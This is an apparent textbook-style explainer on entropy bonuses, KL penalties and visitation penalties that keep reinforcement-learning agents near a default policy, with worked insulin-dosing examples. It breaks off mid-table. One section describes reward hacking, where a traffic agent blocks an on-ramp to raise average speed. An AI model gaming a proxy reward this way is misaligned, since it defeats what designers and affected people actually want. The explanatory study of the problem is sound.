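# Entropy, KL and state-visitation penalties: how each keeps a reinforcement-learning agent near a default behaviour

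## Policies, visited states and what a penalty does

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. The agent observes its situation, acts, receives a reward and enters a new situation, and it repeats this cycle thousands or millions of times. Engineers use the method to train game-playing programs, robot controllers and the language models behind chatbots.

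In many of these uses, engineers subtract from the reward a penalty that grows as the agent's behaviour moves away from a default, which may be a controller already in service, a model that imitates people, or random action. It matters whether they measure this movement in the agent's actions or in the situations it ends up in.

### A controller that doses insulin

A reinforcement-learning agent could control a device that gives insulin to a person with type 1 diabetes. Every few minutes, the device reads the patient's blood glucose and sets a dose. The *state* is all the information the device has: the current reading, earlier readings and recent doses. The *action* is the dose. The next state also depends on meals, exercise and body chemistry, and partly on chance. The *transition probabilities* give the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. A *reward* scores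 every step, for example high for a healthy reading and low for a dangerous one. The *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state.

Later rewards usually count for less. A reward $t$ steps away gets the weight $\gamma^t$, where the *discount factor* $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of the same reward now. The *return* is the expected discounted total. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, multiply that total by $1-\gamma$, which puts it on the same scale as a single step's reward:

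$$J(\pi,R) = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $R$ the reward function, and $s_t$ and $a_t$ the state and action at step $t$. Their experiments include an insulin controller much like this one, trained on a simulator of diabetic patients.

### The share of time spent in each state

A policy gives the odds of each dose. It takes the patient's body as well to determine how often glucose is actually healthy, and the *visitation distribution* records that combined result. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes it as "the discounted share of visits" to each state:

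$$d_\pi(s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\,P_\pi(s_t = s).$$

The weights $1, \gamma, \gamma^2, \dots$ add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, so the factor $1-\gamma$ makes the shares sum to one. Multiplying a state's share by the policy's probability of an action there gives the visitation distribution over state-action pairs, $\mu_\pi(s,a) = d_\pi(s)\,\pi(a\mid s)$. Many papers call either distribution the occupancy measure.

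Suppose there are only two states, healthy and unhealthy, and the patient starts healthy. Under some fixed policy a healthy patient stays healthy at the next step with probability 0.9, and an unhealthy one recovers with probability 0.5. Let $\gamma = 0.9$. The healthy share $h$ then has to satisfy

$$h = 0.1 + 0.9\,\big(0.9\,h + 0.5\,(1-h)\big),$$

where the 0.1 is the weight of the starting step. The solution is $h \approx 0.86$. Without discounting, the long-run share would be 0.83. The discounted figure is a little higher because early steps weigh more and the patient starts out well.

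Now let the reward be 1 in the healthy state and 0 in the other. The return is 0.86, exactly the healthy share. This holds in general:

$$J(\pi,R) = \sum_{s,a}\mu_\pi(s,a)\,R(s,a).$$

The return is the average reward under the visitation distribution. This is because the terms of the discounted sum can be grouped by state-action pair instead of by time step, so that each pair's reward appears once, multiplied by the pair's discounted share of visits. Two policies with the same visitation distribution over state-action pairs therefore earn the same return under every reward function, including one that nobody has managed to write down.

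The identity also simplifies the optimisation problem. Neu, Gómez and Jonsson (2017) point out in *A Unified View of Entropy-Regularized Markov Decision Processes* that the average reward is a linear function of the state-action distribution, so finding the best policy amounts to a linear program over the distributions that the transitions allow. The transitions can rule out desirable distributions. For example, if meals keep pushing glucose up, no policy can visit only healthy states.

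### Four measures, worked on two outcomes

*Entropy* measures how spread out a single distribution is: $H(P) = -\sum_x P(x)\log P(x)$. If the controller chooses between a standard and a reduced dose, the entropy of that choice, using natural logarithms, is 0.69 when the probabilities are 50/50, 0.33 when they are 90/10, and 0 when the choice is certain.

The other three measures compare two distributions. $P$ denotes the trained policy's probabilities, and $Q$ denotes those of the *default policy*, the policy that training is pulled toward (also called the reference, base or prior policy). Suppose the default policy gives the standard dose 90% of the time and the trained policy gives it 50% of the time.

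- *Total variation* is half the sum of the absolute differences: $\tfrac12(|0.5-0.9| + |0.5-0.1|) = 0.40$. It equals the largest gap between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ give to any one event, and it can never exceed 1.
- *KL divergence* is the average log-ratio of the probabilities, taken under $P$: $0.5\log\frac{0.5}{0.9} + 0.5\log\frac{0.5}{0.1} = 0.51$.
- *Chi-squared divergence* is the average squared relative difference, taken under $Q$: $0.9\left(\frac{0.5}{0.9}-1\right)^2 + 0.1\left(\frac{0.5}{0.1}-1\right)^2 = 1.78$.

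The three come apart when the default hardly ever takes one of the actions.

| Default: standard / reduced | Trained: standard / reduced | Total variation | KL | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% / 10% | 50% / 50% | 0.40 | 0.51 | 1.78 |
| 99.9% / 0.1% | 50% / 50% | 0.50 | 2.76 | 249 |

Total variation barely changes. KL rises about fivefold because it depends on the logarithm of how many times more likely the rare action has become. Chi-squared depends on that multiple itself, so it rises 140-fold. If the default never gives the reduced dose, KL and chi-squared are both infinite.

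The table reflects two general inequalities listed in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation* (2019). KL is at least twice the square of total variation and at most $\log(1+\chi^2)$. So a small chi-squared divergence guarantees a small KL, and a small KL guarantees a small total variation. The reverse guarantees hold only if the default gives every outcome some minimum probability.

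KL is also not symmetric. Swapping the two policies in the first row lowers it from 0.51 to 0.37, so it matters which policy the average is taken over. The 0.37 is also the maximum entropy of a two-way choice, 0.69, minus the entropy of the 90/10 choice, 0.33 (the figures are rounded). The KL divergence from a policy to the uniformly random policy always equals the maximum entropy minus the policy's own entropy, so an entropy bonus is a KL penalty whose default policy chooses actions uniformly at random.

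### Penalty, coefficient and limit

Nearly every method in this area fits one template, expected reward minus a coefficient times a distance:

$$\text{maximise}\quad J(\pi,R) - \lambda\, D(\pi,\pi_0).$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the default policy and $\lambda$ is the *penalty coefficient*, the amount of reward subtracted per unit of distance. In an *action penalty*, $D$ is the difference between the two policies' action probabilities, averaged over the states that the trained policy visits. In a *visitation penalty*, $D$ is the difference between the two policies' visitation distributions. Much of the disagreement depends on how these two distances are related.

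Instead of using a penalty, a designer can set a *hard limit* by maximising $J(\pi,R)$ subject to $D(\pi,\pi_0) \le \delta$. The designer then chooses the maximum distance $\delta$ and finds out by optimising how much reward is achievable within it. A penalty sets only how much reward is subtracted per unit of distance, so the designer doesn't know in advance how far the policy will move from $\pi_0$.

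The insulin controller in a single state gives a numerical example of the exchange. Suppose the reduced dose earns 1 more unit of reward than the standard dose, the default chooses the reduced dose 10% of the time, and $D$ is KL. (The best policy here multiplies each default probability by $e^{\text{reward}/\lambda}$ and rescales.) With a coefficient of 1, the trained policy chooses the reduced dose 23% of the time, at a KL of 0.07. A coefficient of 0.5 raises this to 45%, at a KL of 0.41, and a coefficient of 0.25 raises it to 86%, at a KL of 1.58. A hard limit of 0.41 would produce the same policy as the coefficient of 0.5. However, the effect of a coefficient depends on the size of the rewards. If the rewards double, the coefficient of 0.5 gives 86%, while the limit of 0.41 still gives 45%.

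Not every limit has a matching coefficient. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) show in *Position* that in convex problems (roughly, bowl-shaped ones with no separate local optima) the right coefficient recovers the solution of the problem with the limit, but that outside convex problems there may be no such coefficient. Their counterexample minimises $\cos x$ for $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$ while holding $\sin x$ under a limit. Every coefficient below 1 gives $x = \pi/2$, which breaks the limit, while every coefficient above 1 gives $x = 0$, which meets the limit but makes $\cos x$ as large as possible. The correct answer lies between these two values, and no coefficient gives it.

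Whether a reinforcement-learning problem is convex depends on what one optimises over. Neu and colleagues prove that the KL penalty on actions and the KL penalty on state-action distributions are both convex when one optimises over visitation distributions directly. For an algorithm that uses the second penalty, they remark that replacing a limit by a penalty "only amounts to a change in learning rate". In practice, engineers adjust the weights of a neural network, and the problem is not convex in those weights, so the equivalence between a limit and a penalty is a useful guide but not guaranteed.

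Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015) proved in *Trust Region Policy Optimization* that a policy update improves the true return if it improves an estimate of the return minus a coefficient times the largest KL divergence in any state. The coefficient in the proof is $4\epsilon\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $\epsilon$ is the largest advantage or disadvantage of any single action over the policy's average. At $\gamma = 0.99$ this is about 40,000 times $\epsilon$, which would make the steps tiny, so they replaced the penalty with a hard limit on the KL. Enforcing that limit in every state was impractical, so they limited the average over visited states instead. According to *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025), the largest KL in any state is several orders of magnitude above the average that the limit enforces.

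Two years later, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) tried two simpler methods in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. The first is a penalty whose coefficient doubles after an update if the KL was more than 1.5 times a target, and halves if the KL was less than the target divided by 1.5. The second, clipping, removes any gain from moving an action's probability more than a set fraction, such as 20%, away from its old value in the direction that the estimated reward favours. Colletti and Holzinger (2026), in *KLip-PPO*, show that clipping, though it looks like a limit, has the same gradient as a KL penalty whose coefficient varies from sample to sample and jumps at the clipping boundary.

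In both algorithms, the default is the policy just before the update, so the default changes during training. This bounds how much each update can change the policy, but over many updates it can still end up far from where it started.

Ramirez and colleagues recommend limits for non-negotiable requirements, but concede that a penalty may be better for soft preferences and for quantities with no clear threshold. Distance from a default policy usually belongs in the second group. Designers use it as a proxy for something else they worry about, and a KL of 0.41, for example, is not harmful in itself.

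### Why have a default at all

The reward used in training may be wrong. The *true reward* is what the designers want maximised, but the agent does not observe it. Instead, it is trained on a *proxy reward*, which only approximates the true one. Laidlaw and colleagues give an example from traffic control. The designers want short commutes and reward high average speed, because the two go together in ordinary human driving. A policy trained on this proxy learns to stop a self-driving car permanently on the on-ramp. No cars can merge, so highway traffic flows freely and average speed rises, but the drivers behind the stopped car never finish their commutes.

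Their definition of *reward hacking* has two conditions, and both refer to the default policy. First, the proxy must be reasonable, meaning that it correlates with the true reward over the states and actions that the default visits. This excludes proxies such as the true reward with its sign flipped. Second, the policy trained on the proxy must earn less true reward than the default, so that the designers would have done better to keep the default. A mediocre policy that earns at least as much as the default does not count. In the insulin case, the proxy prioritizes the cost of insulin while the true reward measures the patient's health risk, and a policy trained on the proxy alone earns less true reward than the default.

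Limited data is a different problem, though the remedies are similar. A hospital with only its past records has no evidence about doses that no doctor ever gave. It can only guess at their effects, and an optimiser will favour the doses whose benefits are most overestimated. Staying near the doctors' policy keeps the agent where the data support the estimates. Laidlaw and colleagues stress that the problem in that setting is thin coverage, whereas in theirs it is a misspecified reward. More records would help the hospital, but more data would not help the traffic planner, whose agent will still block the ramp however much driving it simulates.

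A penalty that pulls the policy toward the original model also preserves skills that the reward does not measure. A language model can already spell, translate and do arithmetic before reinforcement learning begins, and a reward that measures only politeness does nothing to preserve these skills.

Finally, performance can collapse during training. Algorithms of this family reuse each batch of experience for several updates, and without a constraint the policy can change far more than the batch supports. Schulman and colleagues measured the effect in 2017 on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best run gets 1. Training with neither clipping nor a penalty averaged −0.39. Fixed KL penalties averaged between 0.62 and 0.72, and the best clipping setting averaged 0.82. The negative average is due in large part to one task, which uses a running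 robot called half cheetah. On that task, training with neither clipping nor a penalty ended up much worse than random.

### Four positions

An entropy penalty is meant to keep the policy as random as the reward allows, so that it keeps exploring and does not commit to one course of action. A KL penalty on actions is meant to make the trained policy choose roughly as the default would in each state it visits. A visitation penalty is meant to make the trained policy spend its time in the same states, or the same state-action pairs, as the default. Some researchers would use none of these penalties, because they think the reward itself should express what the designers want and that pulling the agent toward old behaviour holds it back.

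## Keeping the policy random: entropy penalties

*Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning* pays the agent for being unpredictable. At every step, the agent earns the ordinary reward plus a bonus proportional to the entropy of its choice in that state:

$$\text{maximise}\quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\big(r(s_t,a_t)+\alpha\,H(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t))\big)\Big].$$

The number $\alpha$, the *temperature*, sets how much reward one unit of entropy is worth. It is the penalty coefficient under another name.

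### The case for acting randomly

Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018) argue for this objective in *Soft Actor-Critic* and build a widely used algorithm on it. One reason they give is that it encourages exploration. An agent that settles on the first action that works may never find a better one. With the bonus, an agent loses some reward when it rules an action out, so it keeps trying each action until the evidence against it is strong.

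The bonus also encourages the policy to keep using several solutions. If two routes around an obstacle are equally good, always taking one scores the same as mixing the two under the ordinary objective, but an even mix scores highest under the entropy objective. *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies* (2017) reports better exploration in tasks with several separate good solutions. The resulting policies were also better starting points for learning new skills than random policies or policies pretrained on reward alone.

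The third argument is robustness. Haarnoja and colleagues credit Ziebart's work of 2010 with the point that maximum-entropy policies tolerate errors in the agent's model and estimates. *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (2021) makes part of this precise. Its proof uses an identity that, for the actions in a single state, reads

$$H(\pi)=\min_{\Delta}\Big\{\log\sum_a e^{\Delta(a)}-\sum_a\pi(a)\,\Delta(a)\Big\}.$$

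$\Delta(a)$ can be read as the amount an adversary subtracts from the reward for action $a$, and the first term as the adversary's penalty for doing so. Maximising reward plus entropy is then the same as maximising reward under the worst disturbance of this kind. A predictable policy does badly because the adversary can target the one action it always takes. The word "some" in the title is needed because the guarantee covers only one family of disturbances, whose size depends on the temperature, and a badly wrong reward can easily fall outside it.

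Haarnoja and colleagues tested their algorithm on simulated robots, with five training runs per method. It matched earlier algorithms on the easier tasks and beat them by a large margin on the harder ones. DDPG, an older algorithm with a deterministic policy, made no progress on a four-legged robot or two humanoids. They also trained a deterministic variant of their own method on a humanoid with 21 action dimensions, and its results varied far more from run to run. That variant used fixed exploration noise, whereas the original learned its own, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the entropy bonus. The finished policy generally earned more when it always took its average action instead of sampling, so the randomness was useful mainly during training.

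### Why the bonus is a pull toward the uniform policy

For a choice among $n$ actions, the KL divergence from the uniform policy $u$ is $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,u)=\log n-H(\pi)$, where $\log n$ is the maximum entropy. The entropy bonus and the KL penalty therefore differ at each step only by a constant, $\log n$ times the temperature. *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning* (Schulman, Chen and Abbeel, 2017) uses a KL penalty toward an arbitrary reference policy and recovers the usual entropy bonus, "up to a constant", by making that reference uniform. The constant doesn't change the best choice within a state, but it can affect which states the agent seeks out and how long it stays in them.

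### Soft Bellman equations and the softmax policy

Start with a single state in which action $a$ is worth $Q(a)$. Let $Z=\sum_a e^{Q(a)/\alpha}$. For any policy,

$$\sum_a\pi(a)Q(a)+\alpha H(\pi)=\alpha\log Z-\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\big\|\,e^{Q/\alpha}/Z\big).$$

Only the KL term depends on the policy, and it is never negative, so the best policy makes it zero. This is the *softmax* policy $\pi(a)=e^{Q(a)/\alpha}/Z$. Under this policy, the state is worth $\alpha\log Z$.

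For a longer task, repeat the calculation backward from the last step. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, which already includes the entropy the agent will earn there:

$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[V(s')],\qquad V(s)=\alpha\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)/\alpha},$$

$$\pi(a\mid s)=e^{(Q(s,a)-V(s))/\alpha}.$$

The first two are the *soft Bellman equations*. The ordinary Bellman equations use $V(s)=\max_a Q(s,a)$. The soft value exceeds that maximum by at most $\alpha\log n$, and by exactly that much when all $n$ actions are equally good.

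The temperature $\alpha$ determines how strongly the policy favours higher-value actions. If one action is worth 1 more than another, the policy chooses it 2.7 times as often at $\alpha=1$ and about 22,000 times as often at $\alpha=0.1$. *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (2018) notes that the objective becomes the ordinary one as $\alpha$ falls to zero. As $\alpha$ grows, the policy approaches uniform randomness. As with other penalty coefficients, the policy depends only on the ratio of reward to temperature.

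Haarnoja and colleagues found their algorithm particularly sensitive to this ratio. With small rewards, the policy stayed nearly uniform and failed to exploit what it had learned. With large rewards, it learned quickly at first, then became nearly deterministic and got stuck. The best scale differed from task to task. Designers can avoid this tuning by fixing a target for the entropy instead of fixing the temperature. *FERPO* (Sanokowski, Sarmadi and Khadiv, 2026) raises the temperature when average entropy is below the target and lowers it when entropy is above. This turns the penalty into a limit, so the designer picks the amount of randomness directly.

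Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, derives the same equations from probability theory. Suppose each step has a yes-or-no label, "optimal", which is yes with probability $e^{r}$ (after shifting the rewards so that none is positive). The task is to infer which actions the agent probably took, given that every label is yes. Under this condition, the probability of a trajectory (a whole sequence of states and actions) is proportional to its chance under the transition probabilities times $e^{\text{total reward}}$. Slightly worse trajectories are slightly less probable, whereas ordinary optimisation would discard them. If the transitions are deterministic, the policy that best fits this distribution is the one that maximises reward plus entropy.

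Conditioning on success causes a problem when transitions are random, because it also makes lucky outcomes more probable. The value of an uncertain next state becomes $\log\mathbb{E}[e^{V}]$ instead of $\mathbb{E}[V]$. For example, a gamble with a 1% chance of a state worth 0 and a 99% chance of one worth −20 has an average value of −19.8, but the formula gives −4.6, so the agent would prefer the gamble to a safe state worth −5. Levine fixes this by holding the transition probabilities at their true values and fitting only the policy, which restores the average in the soft Bellman equation.

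Levine's derivation assumes that all actions are equally likely beforehand. He points out that this loses no generality, since any other prior distribution over actions, $\pi_0$, can be included in the reward. Adding $\alpha\log\pi_0(a\mid s)$ to the reward turns the entropy bonus into a penalty on the KL divergence from $\pi_0$.

### A bonus in the loss or in the reward

The term "entropy bonus" refers to two quite different methods. Many implementations of proximal policy optimization (PPO) put the bonus in the loss, so each update raises the policy's entropy in the states of the current batch, but the value estimates contain only reward. Soft actor-critic also puts the bonus in the reward, so its value estimates include future entropy. According to Haarnoja and colleagues, entropy in the policy update stops the policy from narrowing too early, while entropy in the value function draws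 the agent toward regions where it can act randomly.

Suppose an agent chooses between a bridge and a field. On the bridge, one of four moves earns 1 and the other three earn nothing. In the field, all four moves earn 0.9. Let $\alpha=0.1$ and ignore discounting.

- With the bonus in the loss, the agent compares rewards of about 1.0 and 0.9, and its softmax policy takes the bridge 73% of the time.
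- With the bonus in the reward, the field gains $0.1\log 4=0.14$ and is worth 1.04. The bridge is still worth 1.00, because the agent has to act almost deterministically there. The agent now takes the bridge only 40% of the time.

The second agent gives up reward to reach a place that leaves it more choice. That may be sensible if the designers expect disturbances, since a slip that would be harmless in the field would be disastrous on the bridge. The entropy bonus therefore changes which states the agent visits, even though its formula refers only to actions.

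The constant $\log n$ also matters in tasks that end when the agent reaches a goal. An entropy bonus over a finite set of actions is never negative, so adding it to the reward at each step encourages the agent to take longer. A KL penalty toward the uniform policy can only lower the reward or leave it unchanged, so it encourages the agent to finish sooner.

Choe and Kim (2024), in *Maximum Entropy On-Policy Actor-Critic via Entropy Advantage Estimation*, demonstrate the dawdling in a small grid room where the shortest path takes 10 steps. They added entropy to PPO's reward at temperatures from 0.002 to 0.004. At the low end, the agent acted almost deterministically, and at the high end it wandered indefinitely. To remedy this, they estimate future entropy separately from future reward, with its own discount factor. With a factor of 0.9 instead of 0.99, entropy more than a few dozen steps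 away hardly counts. With this change, the agent learned a nearly optimal random policy and was less sensitive to the temperature.

### What a uniform anchor means for drift

An entropy bonus limits drift only from the uniform policy. That is reasonable for a robot that starts with no learned behaviour, but moving a policy that already works well toward the uniform policy usually makes it much worse.

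A language model might choose each token, a word or piece of a word, from 50,000 possibilities. Wherever the reward doesn't distinguish between tokens, the best policy under an entropy bonus is uniform over all 50,000, which produces gibberish. A KL penalty toward the original model would keep that model's probabilities for those choices. Even where one token is better than all the rest, its value must exceed theirs by 13 times the temperature for the softmax policy to give it a 90% probability.

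Adding a KL penalty toward a recent version of the policy doesn't remove this pull. Sanokowski and colleagues combine an entropy bonus with a KL penalty toward a default policy, the one that collected the latest data. They prove that if the value estimates and temperature stay fixed, and each update is exact and followed by a refresh of the default, the policy converges to the same softmax it would reach without the KL penalty. The KL coefficient affects only how fast it converges.

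### Entropy collapse in language-model training

Language-model training more often has the opposite problem, called *entropy collapse*. The model rapidly loses randomness during reinforcement learning, settles on a narrow set of responses and stops exploring. *EPO* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a primary challenge in the field and reviews several responses from 2025. Cui and colleagues, for example, use clipping and a KL penalty to restrain the tokens that contribute most to the collapse. Cheng and colleagues add a capped entropy term to the estimate of how good each token was.

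Xu and colleagues argue that agents working over many turns have a different problem with entropy, which swings up and down. They studied two text-based benchmarks, ScienceWorld (science experiments) and ALFWorld (household tasks), where a task can take more than 30 turns and the only reward is for success at the end. Their method, EPO, adds an entropy bonus averaged over all turns, together with a penalty on tokens whose entropy is too far above or below the average over all earlier training steps. They applied it to PPO and to GRPO, a variant that scores each attempt against other attempts at the same task. The models had 7 billion parameters on ScienceWorld and 3 billion on ALFWorld, with three training runs per setting.

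| Average success after convergence | Seen task variants: without → with EPO | Unseen task variants: without → with EPO |
|---|---|---|
| ScienceWorld, PPO | 38.4% → 96.8% | 39.1% → 96.2% |
| ScienceWorld, GRPO | 81.6% → 83.8% | 80.9% → 81.3% |
| ALFWorld, PPO | 72.3% → 73.4% | 70.9% → 74.3% |
| ALFWorld, GRPO | 63.3% → 75.8% | 63.5% → 75.4% |

The headline improvement of 152% comes from the first row, where PPO alone did badly. GRPO alone reached 82% on the same tasks, and adding EPO improved that very little. On ALFWorld, EPO lowered PPO's peak success on seen variants from 95.8% to 85.4%.

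In an ablation on ScienceWorld, the entropy bonus without the smoothing penalty levelled off at 50–60% success, against 80–100% for the full method. So most of the benefit came from preventing swings in entropy rather than raising it. In the successful runs, entropy fell smoothly from 1.2 to 0.3. The explanation for the swings is less settled. Xu and colleagues also tried larger bonuses for early turns than for late ones, but they report in one place that this left late-turn entropy nearly unchanged and in another that it made it drop too fast.

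EPO keeps the policy's entropy near a level taken from the policy's own past. This doesn't keep the model near its original behaviour, because two policies with the same entropy can give high probability to entirely different tokens.

### Uniform over which actions?

For continuous actions such as muscle commands, the direction in which the entropy bonus pulls the policy depends on where the programmer measures entropy. A common design draws an unbounded number from a bell curve and then squashes it into the permitted range. Entropy measured before squashing depends only on the curve's width and has no maximum, so the bonus always rewards a wider curve, and squashing turns the extreme numbers into commands near the limits. Entropy measured after squashing is highest when commands are uniform over the permitted range, so the bonus pulls the centre of the curve toward the middle of the range.

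*Where Entropy Is Measured Matters* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared the two with each other and with no bonus, using PPO on a walking task with 80 muscles. The comparison was repeated in separate code on a simulated dog that has to stand. Each setting had three training runs, of 145 million steps for the walker and 3 million for the dog. An action is "near a limit" if it is within 5% of either end of the range. A uniformly random policy would choose such actions 10% of the time.

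| Entropy bonus | Walker: near a limit | Walker: return | Dog: near a limit | Dog: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before squashing | 71.4% | 13,829 | 45.6% | 471 |
| None | 29.8% | 16,011 | 23.6% | 464 |
| After squashing | 18.8% | 15,539 | 5.3% | 594 |

The bonus measured before squashing made the executed commands much less uniform than having no bonus. Soft actor-critic measures entropy after squashing, but many PPO implementations measure it before. The effect on return is less clear. Having no bonus was best for the walker, while the bonus measured after squashing was best for the dog. He and colleagues make no general claim about return, since they had only three runs each. On the dog task, they also penalised the centre of the curve directly. This gave nearly the same centres as the bonus after squashing, but a return of only 465, so the bonus must also have helped in another way,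 perhaps through the curve's width.

### Random actions do not cover the states evenly

Suppose an agent must pass through a corridor of 20 doors, each with one button that opens it and another that sends the agent back to the start. If the agent presses buttons at random, its action entropy is as high as possible, yet it spends about half its time at the first door and gets through all 20 in about one attempt in a million. An agent that always presses the right button visits every door equally often, with zero action entropy.

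Hazan, Kakade and colleagues (2018), in *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration*, therefore maximise the entropy of the visitation distribution itself, $H(d_\pi)$. This is harder than it sounds, because averaging two policies does not average the states they visit. Suppose two successive left-or-right choices lead to one of three final states, with the middle one reachable from either side. The first policy goes left with probability 2/3, then splits evenly if it went left and always goes right otherwise. It reaches each final state a third of the time, and so does its mirror image. But the policy that averages their action probabilities reaches the three states with probabilities 3/8, 1/4 and 3/8. Hazan and colleagues use a six-state example to prove that state entropy is not a concave function of the policy, so simple hill-climbing on the policy may get stuck. It is concave in the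 visitation distribution, and their algorithm takes advantage of this:

1. Estimate how often the current mixture of policies visits each state.
2. Give each state a reward that is higher the more rarely the mixture visits it (roughly, minus the logarithm of its share of visits).
3. Find a policy that does nearly as well as possible on this reward.
4. Add that policy to the mixture with a small weight, and repeat.

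To run the mixture, the agent picks one policy at random at the start and follows it throughout. For smooth objectives, the number of rounds needed to get within $\varepsilon$ of the best achievable value grows like $\frac1\varepsilon\log\frac1\varepsilon$, regardless of the number of states. Entropy isn't smooth near zero, and correcting for this makes the number of rounds grow with the number of states. Each round also requires a good planner and a good estimate of the visitation distribution, both of which are hard to get in a large problem.

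State entropy is no better than action entropy at keeping an agent near a default policy. It rewards the agent for leaving the states that the default visits most often, unless the default already visits all states evenly. However, Hazan and colleagues note that the same algorithm can minimise the KL divergence from $d_\pi$ to any chosen distribution over states. Choosing the default policy's own state distribution gives a visitation penalty.

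Dupty, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents*, apply a simple version of state coverage to language models. They cite Ashlag and colleagues (2025), who found that state entropy spreads an agent over several workable routes, while action entropy mostly adds noise along one. But they worry that a strong reward for novelty would lead the agent to explore things irrelevant to the task. So they instead subtract a small penalty, one fortieth of the reward for success, whenever an observation repeats an earlier one from the same attempt.

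Two PPO agents, identical except that only one had the penalty, trained on ALFWorld for 100 steps and were tested on the same 128 tasks in rooms they hadn't seen in training. The penalty cut the share of repeated observations from 62% to 37% and raised the share of tasks in which the agent found the object it was looking for from 65% to 86%. The exact size of the gain is uncertain because the test used one small model (1.5 billion parameters) and one training run per setting.

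## Staying close to a default policy, action by action: KL penalties

A KL penalty replaces the uniform policy of maximum-entropy learning with one that already does something useful:

$$\text{maximise}\quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\big(r(s_t,a_t)-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid s_t))\big)\Big].$$

Much of the KL penalty's appeal is that it is easy to compute. For a sampled action, it is the logarithm of the ratio of the trained policy's probability to the default's, and the two networks provide these probabilities directly. It needs no model of the environment and no estimate of how often either policy visits each state. For a language model, the extra work is mainly running each response through a frozen copy of the original model.

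The default also contains information that the reward lacks. In *Information Asymmetry in KL-Regularized RL*, Galashov, Jayakumar and colleagues (2019) accept the usual reasons for an entropy bonus but find a uniform default hard to justify when there are many possible actions.

### From passive dynamics to language models

The idea comes from control theory. Todorov (2009), in *Efficient computation of optimal actions*, starts from a system's *passive dynamics*, how it would behave if the controller did nothing. The controller can choose any transition probabilities, but the KL divergence between those and the passive ones is added to its cost. In his simplest example, the passive system is a fair coin and heads has a cost of 1. The best controller biases the coin to 27% heads, for a total cost of 0.38. Forcing tails every time would raise the total to 0.69, all of it from the KL divergence.

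Todorov chose KL largely because it simplifies the mathematics. The best action has a closed formula, and the Bellman equation becomes linear. On a map of 190,914 internet routers, his method approximated shortest paths about five times faster than standard dynamic programming. The penalty also rules out any transition that the passive dynamics never make, so a controller can't jump straight to the goal.

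An action in this framework is a distribution over next states, so a controller whose actions stay close to the default also stays close to it in the states it reaches next. Most later methods lack this property because they compare the probabilities of actions, and the environment determines where those actions lead.

Later researchers began to learn the default instead of fixing it. In 2017, Teh and colleagues introduced Distral, which trains policies for several tasks alongside a shared default that imitates them all. Galashov and colleagues also learn the default, but withhold some of the agent's information from it. With all of that information, the default would copy the agent and the penalty would vanish. If the default receives only the state of a four-legged robot's joints and not the target, it can at best average the agent's behaviour over all targets, which amounts to learning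 how to walk. The agent is then penalized only for departing from ordinary walking. This sped up learning considerably on some of their tasks, even though the default started untrained.

In 2017, Jaques and colleagues applied the KL penalty to models that generate sequences, under the name "conservative fine-tuning". Ziegler and colleagues (2019) combined it with a reward model trained on human judgements of which of two texts is better. Stiennon and colleagues (2020) used this combination to train models to write summaries, and Ouyang and colleagues (2022) used it to train them to follow instructions in general. The default policy in this method is the language model as it was before reinforcement learning, and it stays fixed.

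### The policy that the penalty selects

Take a single state and drop the time index. Collecting the logarithms turns the objective into

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,r(a)-\lambda\sum_a\pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}=-\lambda\sum_a\pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)\,e^{r(a)/\lambda}}.$$

The denominator on the right is almost a probability distribution, but it doesn't sum to one. Dividing it by its sum, $Z=\sum_a\pi_0(a)e^{r(a)/\lambda}$, gives

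$$\pi^*(a)=\frac{\pi_0(a)\,e^{r(a)/\lambda}}{Z},\qquad \text{objective}=\lambda\log Z-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

As in the derivation of the softmax policy, only the KL term depends on $\pi$, so the best policy is $\pi^*$. When $\pi_0$ is uniform, $\pi^*$ is the same as the softmax policy.

In a longer task, the same argument applies in each state, with the action's long-run value $Q(s,a)$ in place of $r(a)$. For a language model, the next state is the text so far plus the chosen token, with no outside randomness, so one can treat a whole response as a single action. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the proof in this form, for complete trajectories. The KL penalty is the same either way, because the KL divergence between two models' distributions over responses equals the expected sum of their token-by-token divergences.

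The formula is easiest to interpret as a ratio:

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)}=\frac{\pi_0(a)}{\pi_0(b)}\;e^{(r(a)-r(b))/\lambda}.$$

If two actions earn the same reward, the trained policy prefers one to the other exactly as strongly as the default did.

Suppose a language model gives one of three replies to a question: a vague one 90% of the time, a correct and clear one 9% of the time, and a correct but garbled one 1% of the time. The reward depends only on correctness, so it is 0 for the vague reply and 1 for each of the others.

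| Policy | Vague (reward 0) | Clear (reward 1) | Garbled (reward 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
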